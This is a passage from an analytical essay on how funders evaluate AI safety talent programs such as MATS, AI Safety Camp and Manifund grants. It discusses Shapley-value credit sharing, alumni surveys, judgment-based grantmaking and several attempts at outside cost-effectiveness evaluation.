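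His framework does rule out some ways of dividing credit, such as the marketing practice of giving it all to the last advertisement a customer saw. A fellowship that takes full credit for everyone it places does much the same.

Weitze also separates communication from decisions. He thinks funders who can specify the decision and work out the best option directly should do that instead of dividing credit first. When either later program was enough, the best option is easy to find. The funder should close the fellowship and keep the course and the cheaper project program, which together produce the same researcher for $40,000. The funder couldn't identify that option from the credit shares, because the fellowship and the project program each get 1/6 of the credit for her. Their counterfactual impacts of zero are more informative, but only for closing one of them. Once the fellowship has closed,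 the project program becomes necessary and its impact rises from zero to one.

A donor who can influence only one program should judge it by its counterfactual impact, and a funder who supports several should compare combinations of programs. The Shapley value is more useful after the programs have run, for example when they publish results that readers will add together or when a funder wants to divide a prize.

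### Apollo Research and other shared successes

At least three programs and funders cite Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, as part of their impact. Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence. He explains on MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let future colleagues see each other's work before having to commit.

Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf, lists Apollo among its greatest successes. Three of these grantmakers gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. AI Safety Camp's organizers count two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among the camp's alumni, in a list that Arb Research reproduces. Arb Research also says that Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo, is apparently the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal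 in their move into AI safety.

These claims are compatible because they concern different things. Hobbhahn's is about whether Apollo would exist. Apollo launched with eight people in May 2023, three months before Manifund's first grant to it, so Manifund's money could only have helped it grow or survive. The camp may have brought in some of the people without influencing the decision to start an organization.

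Manifund calls the grant less exciting than some others because Apollo had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But its estimate of a roughly tenfold return depends on how much it thinks Apollo raised in 2026, with no deduction for the chance that Apollo would have raised Manifund's $335,000 elsewhere. On Manifund's figures, its grants made up about 14% of the $2.3 million that Apollo had received from the three funders. Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo another $2,178,700, as described in *Apollo Research General Support*.

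Even a perfect division of credit among these funders would leave out MATS, the camp and the founders. If MATS and some source of early money were the only necessary contributors, each would have a Shapley value of one half. Manifund and the other funders would then split the funders' half, and Manifund's part could be close to zero if the others would have provided the money without it.

Timaeus is a similar case. Hoogland credits MATS with speeding up Timaeus's research agenda, and Manifund says its grantmakers provided the initial funding of $143,000. Those grantmakers included Kidd of MATS and Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hobbhahn at MATS and also helped fund Apollo through Manifund. So the same person can appear in both programs' accounts, first as a trainer and then as a funder.

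Manifund treats its Timaeus grant like a stake in a start-up. Timaeus later merged with an organization called Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, which is 53 times what it paid and more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants. One advantage of this method is that stakes in an organization, unlike counterfactual claims, cannot add up to more than 100%. But the method measures the value of research by how much another funder gave for it, and for the field as a whole, that $160 million is a cost. The grant shows only that Coefficient Giving expects good research from the organization.

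Manifund and MATS both supported Joseph Bloom, whom MATS presents as a successful alumnus. He got $25,000 through Manifund in July 2023, which paid for six months of research, and his MATS cohort began the following January. He had already been doing independent research for six months before the grant, so either program could have sped up or improved his work, but neither can easily claim to have brought him into the field.

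### Records, surveys and whole sequences

If every program shared records of who attended and when, an evaluator could match the lists and count each person once, which would solve the simplest part of the problem. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* mentions that Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database for sharing information about participants and job applicants with their consent. To be useful here, it would need a way to recognize the same person across programs, the dates of each program, and a common definition of working in AI safety. Records of rejections and declined offers would also help, because they show which other programs a person could have attended.

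Counting each person once shows how many researchers passed through the programs, but not which programs they needed. To learn that, an evaluator would have to know what happens to similar people who attended different combinations of programs. Three programs have only eight possible combinations, but ten have 1,024, so a dataset of a few hundred people would include nobody from most of them. People who attend three programs are also likely to be more committed than people who attend one, so comparing them raises the same selection problem as studies of a single program.

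According to Weitze, no standard experiment can identify his upper and lower shares on its own. Assigning people directly to a later program would override their choice to attend it, and that choice may be part of what the earlier program changed. He suggests randomizing eligibility instead, but this still requires an assumption about whether the joint effects are positive or negative on average. Here, one lottery could decide who may take the course and another who may enter the fellowship, with everyone free to decline.

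Surveys are more practical. The most thorough example is Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people who were doing or considering work on global catastrophic risks and related problems. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) replied. Respondents received $200 each, or about $43,000 in total. They probably spent around three hours each on the questions, which adds up to over 600 hours before any analysis.

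Open Philanthropy's survey asked people to name the four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact, and to rate 34 organizations, works and discussion platforms on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". It also asked them to pick the three most helpful of the 34. The analysts then calculated each influence's share of the credit from these answers, rather than asking respondents to divide up 100% themselves. They gave each rating a number of points, added up the points for each influence, and divided by the total. In one version, they also gave more weight to respondents whose careers they expected to do more good.

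No influence got more than 10% of the points, and the most successful ones got about 40 times as many as the least successful. The shares add up to 100% because the analysts divided by the total, so they cannot overstate the joint result as separate claims can. But a share of points is not a Shapley value or a counterfactual impact, because an essential course and a useful but replaceable fellowship get the same number of points if both "helped a lot".

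The shares also depend on the choice of categories. If a survey offers only programs as answers, programs will get all the credit. When respondents named factors in their own words, about 62% of their answers fell outside the organizations, works, platforms and specific people that the analysts counted separately, including some about family or character.

Even this survey could not separate credit for a funder from credit for the programs it funded. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own place in the ranking because it did not know how much respondents were crediting it for grants to other organizations on the list. It had also run the survey, and respondents knew it could see their names. When a respondent credited a program that two organizations ran together, the analysts gave each organization half the credit.

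A better survey for dividing credit would ask about combinations of programs. For our researcher, it would ask for the eight chances in the table above, starting with "How likely is it that you would be in this field if none of these programs had existed?" The answers would let us calculate every counterfactual impact and Shapley value. But people already struggle to say what they would have done without one program, and an alumnus of five programs would have to answer 32 such questions. A reasonable compromise would be to ask only about the two or three most important programs, and about losing all of them at once.

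The other approach is to evaluate the whole sequence of programs without dividing the credit. Suppose that in one year 500 people take a course at $300 each, 50 continue to a project program at $5,000 each, and 15 win fellowships at $40,000 each. The total cost is $1 million. If eight of these people become researchers and would not have done so if none of the programs had existed, the sequence costs $125,000 per additional researcher.

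An evaluator would need each program's full budget, the number of people who move from one stage to the next, and the number who enter later without having taken the course. The evaluator would also need an estimate of how many people would have become researchers without any of the programs. A comparison group for that estimate is harder to find than one for a single program, because people who miss out on one program often attend another. Comparing regions or years with and without the programs might help, though interest in AI safety has grown so quickly that years are hard to compare.

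The total also does not show where to spend the next dollar. If the fellowship is full and keeps turning away strong applicants, doubling the course would cost $150,000 and might give the fellowship a better choice of people without adding any researchers. If the fellowship cannot fill its places, doubling the course might be the best use of the money. Holton hoped to model how funders should divide money between programs that convert people to AI safety and programs that speed up those already on their way. The Center for AI Safety's models could not do this because they treated each program separately, and the value of another course place depends on how many places later programs have.

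## Whether funders should rely on these models

The Center for AI Safety published its models as a starting point for discussion. It meant them to support its decisions, not determine them, according to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The center hoped they would help it identify which assumptions its view of a program depends on, what it most needs to learn, how large the program should be, and how to divide money among programs. It also expected models to make disagreements easier to discuss, because two people who disagree about a program can look for the input they differ on and see how much it changes the result.

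The comments under Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp contain a small example. A commenter started from 333 research years per $1 million, which is what about 33 new researchers would produce if each worked for ten years. After learning that the center discounts later research by 20% a year, the commenter counted ten years of work as 4.5 and assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists and the rest contribute nothing:

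333 × 0.45 / 2 ≈ 75

Someone who accepts the second assumption but rejects the discount gets 167. The two people may never agree, but they know their estimates differ by a factor of 2.2, entirely because of the discount rate.

There is little evidence that the models changed what the center itself did. The center wrote in 2023 that the models had assisted its evaluations of student and professional programs, but those evaluations are the published analyses. The center had already replaced MLSS, its summer course, when the analyses came out. The modeling may have contributed to that choice, but there appears to be no public account of the center starting, cutting or expanding a program because of a model's results.

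### The case for judgment

GiveWell recommends global health charities and publishes its cost-effectiveness estimates for them. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked whether anyone publishes similar estimates for AI safety charities, such as how much a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who takes commissions for this kind of analysis, answered that nobody could do it with anything close to GiveWell's rigor. He said a rough estimate would need made-up numbers for very uncertain inputs, and that changing them would radically change the result, but he still thought such estimates were underrated.

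Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, gave further reasons in a personal capacity. She said that estimates go out of date quickly, because a line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years and an organization that works with one political party may become much less effective after an election. GiveWell can use much slower evidence, and she mentioned one study she believed took eight years to carry out and publish. She also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to the estimates, and that comparing AI safety with global health raises hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

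The point about speed is strong, because within three years of the center's models, AI agents could do some of the research the models use as their reference topic. But a grantmaker's intuitions about a fast-moving field go out of date too, and some grants are large enough to justify an estimate that lasts only a year. A $100,000 evaluation would pay for itself if it improved the return on a $10 million grant by 1%. The philosophical questions matter a great deal for a donor choosing between a fellowship and malaria nets, but much less for one choosing between two fellowships whose graduates do the same work.

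Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is fairly open about relying on judgment. Bergal argues from surveys and career histories that simple programs reliably change what people work on. To compare capacity-building with direct work, she offers her own intuitions and those of some colleagues, and says that people could make a variety of plausible cases. She thinks many of the people technical and policy organizations are now hiring could found or help lead a capacity-building organization, and would have more impact there.

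Bergal could not have made these decisions from the survey data alone. In 2023, 82 of 329 respondents named a university group among their top four influences, while only 6 named MATS, which was at most about two years old. The counts don't reflect what each program cost. Turning them into a budget takes judgment, and Bergal's team of 11 gave away about $14 million per staff member in 2025.

Her belief that capacity-building was several times more impactful than technical grantmaking is also a cost-effectiveness estimate, but its inputs are unpublished. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking are significantly better than they were in 2021. Other funders can't tell how much of the original advantage remains.

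Coefficient Giving may do more modeling than it publishes. Kidd of MATS has written that the funder carried out several highly detailed investigations of the fellowship's impact and never released them. He suspects that its staff are better at this kind of evaluation than an independent evaluator would be, because it requires detailed knowledge of new research directions and overall strategy. People in the field still disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback was good or bad for safety. A commenter replied that choosing grants and measuring effects are different jobs, and that GiveWell relies on specialists to measure what a treatment does. This seems right, because a funder with expertise in AI safety can better judge what a researcher's work is worth but would still need to find out what rejected applicants went on to do.

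Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, combines the two approaches. One of its staff wrote in Trazzi's thread that its method is a bit different from GiveWell's but does use cost-effectiveness estimates. The employee did not explain how much weight Longview gives these estimates when it compares opportunities in technical research, field-building and policy.

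### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS has described in some detail how it made a similar kind of choice for its winter 2023–24 program. Its executives reviewed potential mentors by asking:

- How much would this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk, on the margin?
- What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- What is the exploration value? For example, could the agenda lead to a new paradigm if the field turns out to need one?
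- How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
- What would the person do with the time otherwise?
- How would supporting this person and their fellows affect the ideas and talent in the wider field?

MATS says that a mentor's value depends on which others it has already chosen, so mentors' values do not simply add up. Suppose two interpretability mentors would each be worth 10 alone but 14 together, because their work overlaps, and a third mentor, on another topic, would add 8 to any group. Ranking the three individually and taking the top two would give MATS a total of 14, while taking one interpretability mentor and the third mentor would give it 18. A model could account for this by assigning a value to every possible group, but there are about 2 million ways to choose 23 mentors from 30 candidates.

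MATS therefore tries to build a varied portfolio of agendas that would still be useful if some of them failed. But that winter, 52% of fellows' presentations were on interpretability, a share MATS planned to reduce. MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that the field had roughly 500 technical researchers, so its choices could noticeably change what the field studied.

The questions cover much of what a cost-effectiveness model would. Answering the one about a mentor's time requires a counterfactual, and MATS also considered the value of each additional fellow when it allocated places. It might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a less experienced mentor a first, but it might allocate that first fellow before giving the experienced mentor an eighth. However, nobody outside MATS can see how it weighs the answers against each other, and two executives who disagreed about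 a mentor might not be able to tell exactly why.

### Attempts at outside evaluation

Lydia Nottingham tried to evaluate AI safety nonprofits for Manifund in 2025. She describes the result in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, based on about 20 hours of thinking. She couldn't assess all of the more than 50 organizations in that time, so she first sorted them by their aims. Some develop checks that stop companies from building or releasing unsafe models, and others develop techniques that make models safer. A third category, "facilitating", covers work that supports the other two.

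She then looked for organizations developing safety techniques with superintelligent systems in mind. She found 13. Six were publicly seeking donations, and she was "pretty unsure how to rank" them. Her main conclusion was that donors need to see more of the large funders' reasoning. A donor who finds a project that Open Philanthropy has not funded can't tell whether Open Philanthropy rejected it, had never heard of it, or was waiting for an application. She also suggested that Manifund invite expert comments, including anonymous ones, and ask organizations why they had not found money elsewhere.

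In *Announcing Manival*, Nottingham (2025) acknowledged that she had not produced a cost-effectiveness model. She and two colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to research grant applications and score them on criteria the funder chooses. They wanted to see whether it could replicate their taste. Such a tool could save a grantmaker time and make the criteria explicit, but its scores could match the grantmaker's judgment even if that judgment was wrong.

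In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski asked Manifund's donors for between $500 and $3,000 to compare organizations by the people they reached, their papers and citations, and their funding. Kidd offered part of the money because he wanted more public impact analysis and knew of very little, though he suspected the project would be hard and need a larger budget. He declared a conflict of interest, since he helps run MATS and makes grants through Manifund. He asked Kniejski to publish the key results so others could find discrepancies. Chen, of Manifund, doubted that cost-effectiveness was a good measure for research, where output is much harder to measure than in global health. He suggested starting with one or two organizations and publishing the method for criticism first.

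The project ended before it produced a comparison. Kniejski said that he did not need the money and that it might do more good elsewhere. After reading about the organizations' plans, he had also concluded that "no one knows what to do when it comes to technical research", though he thought field-building and governance might be different. Three of the four estimates he had found were about field-building programs: the Center for AI Safety's models, Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, and MATS's assessment of itself. This supports his view of field-building.

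An evaluation is easier to finish when the output is public. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimated how many minutes people spent watching each channel and divided by the cost. They weighted the minutes by the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much the two evaluators themselves agreed with the message. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar.

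Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, replied that his short videos should have scored 389 instead of 18. He put their cost at $8,000, not $24,000, and said the viewing figures were too low by an order of magnitude. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, saying it included unpaid work. If Abramovitch was right about the cost and Trazzi was right about the viewing time, the score should have been about 130, roughly seven times the original. This correction was possible because YouTube records how long people watch.

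The weights are much harder to correct. Abramovitch and Chen weighted the audience of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, three times as heavily as that of another channel, Rational Animations. One reason was that several people said they worked in AI safety partly because of Miles's videos. Those careers would be the main result in an evaluation of a field-building program, but here they only affect a weight on viewing time. Abramovitch and Chen also estimate average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness, and they caution against large funding shifts based on their results. Abramovitch planned to extend the work to field-building programs such as MATS, but in April 2026 Chen wrote that Manifund had no further evaluations in the pipeline.

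### Newer efforts in 2026

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, comes closer to what a donor needs to know. For each of 18 proposals, the company's AI system estimated the chance of a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it. For AI Safety Camp, the outcome was that recognized safety organizations or researchers would adopt two of the camp's outputs. The estimated chance was 16% with no donation, 20% with $20,000 and 26% with $50,000.

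Unlike placement shares, these forecasts account for what would happen without the donation. But they probably measure the wrong outcome for the camp. Arb Research concluded that the camp's largest contribution was new researchers, and a new researcher adds nothing to the forecast outcome unless other organizations use the camp's outputs. The outcomes also differ between proposals, so the employee warns against reading the list as a ranking. Each proposal will receive only one level of funding, so nobody can check an individual estimate of a donation's effect. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the method because it makes the tool.

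A new funding platform, grantmaking.ai, relies on public judgment instead. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with decisions in weeks rather than months. Most applications are public, and the platform has set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). For grants this small, a detailed model would often waste money. At $50 an hour, 100 hours of analysis would cost $5,000, a quarter of a $20,000 grant.

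Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how grant applicants monitor their outcomes. Common standards would help evaluators even if funders continued to make every decision by judgment.

### Decisions a rough model can improve

A rough model is most useful for comparing two versions of the same program. If both versions attract similar people, the value of each additional researcher is about the same and cancels out:

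cost-effectiveness of B / cost-effectiveness of A = (effect per person in B / effect per person in A) × (cost per person in A / cost per person in B)

A version that costs 20% less per person is therefore better if it keeps more than 80% of the effect. Organizers considering a shorter course or fewer staff may be able to judge that, even if they don't know how many careers the program has changed. The same reasoning applies to a budget cut, such as the smaller awards in the center's cheaper workshop. This reasoning holds only if the program can use the savings well, for example by filling extra places with equally promising people.

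Biased surveys can also help with such choices. MATS's 2025 alumni survey overrepresents successful alumni, but if respondents overrate every part of the program about equally, their answers still show which parts matter more. Thirty-two credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from staff. If MATS had to save money, this would be some reason to consider cutting staff support first, depending on its cost.

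MATS already uses an explicit formula to choose among applicants. For fellows doing empirical research in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, it calculated

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

and reduced the research score for people whose experience was less relevant. The top 600 or so went on to apply to individual mentors. These weights may be no better founded than the Center for AI Safety's, but MATS can compare the scores with how the fellows perform and revise the formula before its next cohort. No such test is available for a weight that depends on what an undergraduate will be doing in 2050.

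A funder can also use a model to work out how precise its evidence needs to be. In the earlier example, 100 extra places at MATS cost $4.08 million and 80 of the fellows end up in the field. A funder willing to pay $250,000 per additional researcher needs at least 17 of them, so the grant is worthwhile if no more than 63 of the 100 would have entered anyway. An estimate of 30 to 50 would be very imprecise but still enough to justify the grant. If the plausible range were 55 to 75, the funder would have to pay for better evidence or rely on judgment. The $250,000 threshold is also a judgment, but the funder can state it in advance and apply it to every fellowship.

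Ranking different kinds of programs is much harder because few of the uncertain assumptions cancel out. In the center's models, the choice of discount rate can reverse the ranking of a student program and a professional one. Including YouTube channels adds to the difficulty because a funder must also decide how many viewers count as much as one researcher.

Neel Nanda suggested in Trazzi's thread that evaluators estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under each of several worldviews, stating the assumptions behind each. Funders could then use the estimates that match their own view, whether they expect AI systems to replace human researchers within five years or to need human supervision for decades. This would make the models more useful to people with settled views. A funder who gives each view a 50% chance would still have to decide how to divide the money, and could reasonably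 support some programs that look good under only one of them.
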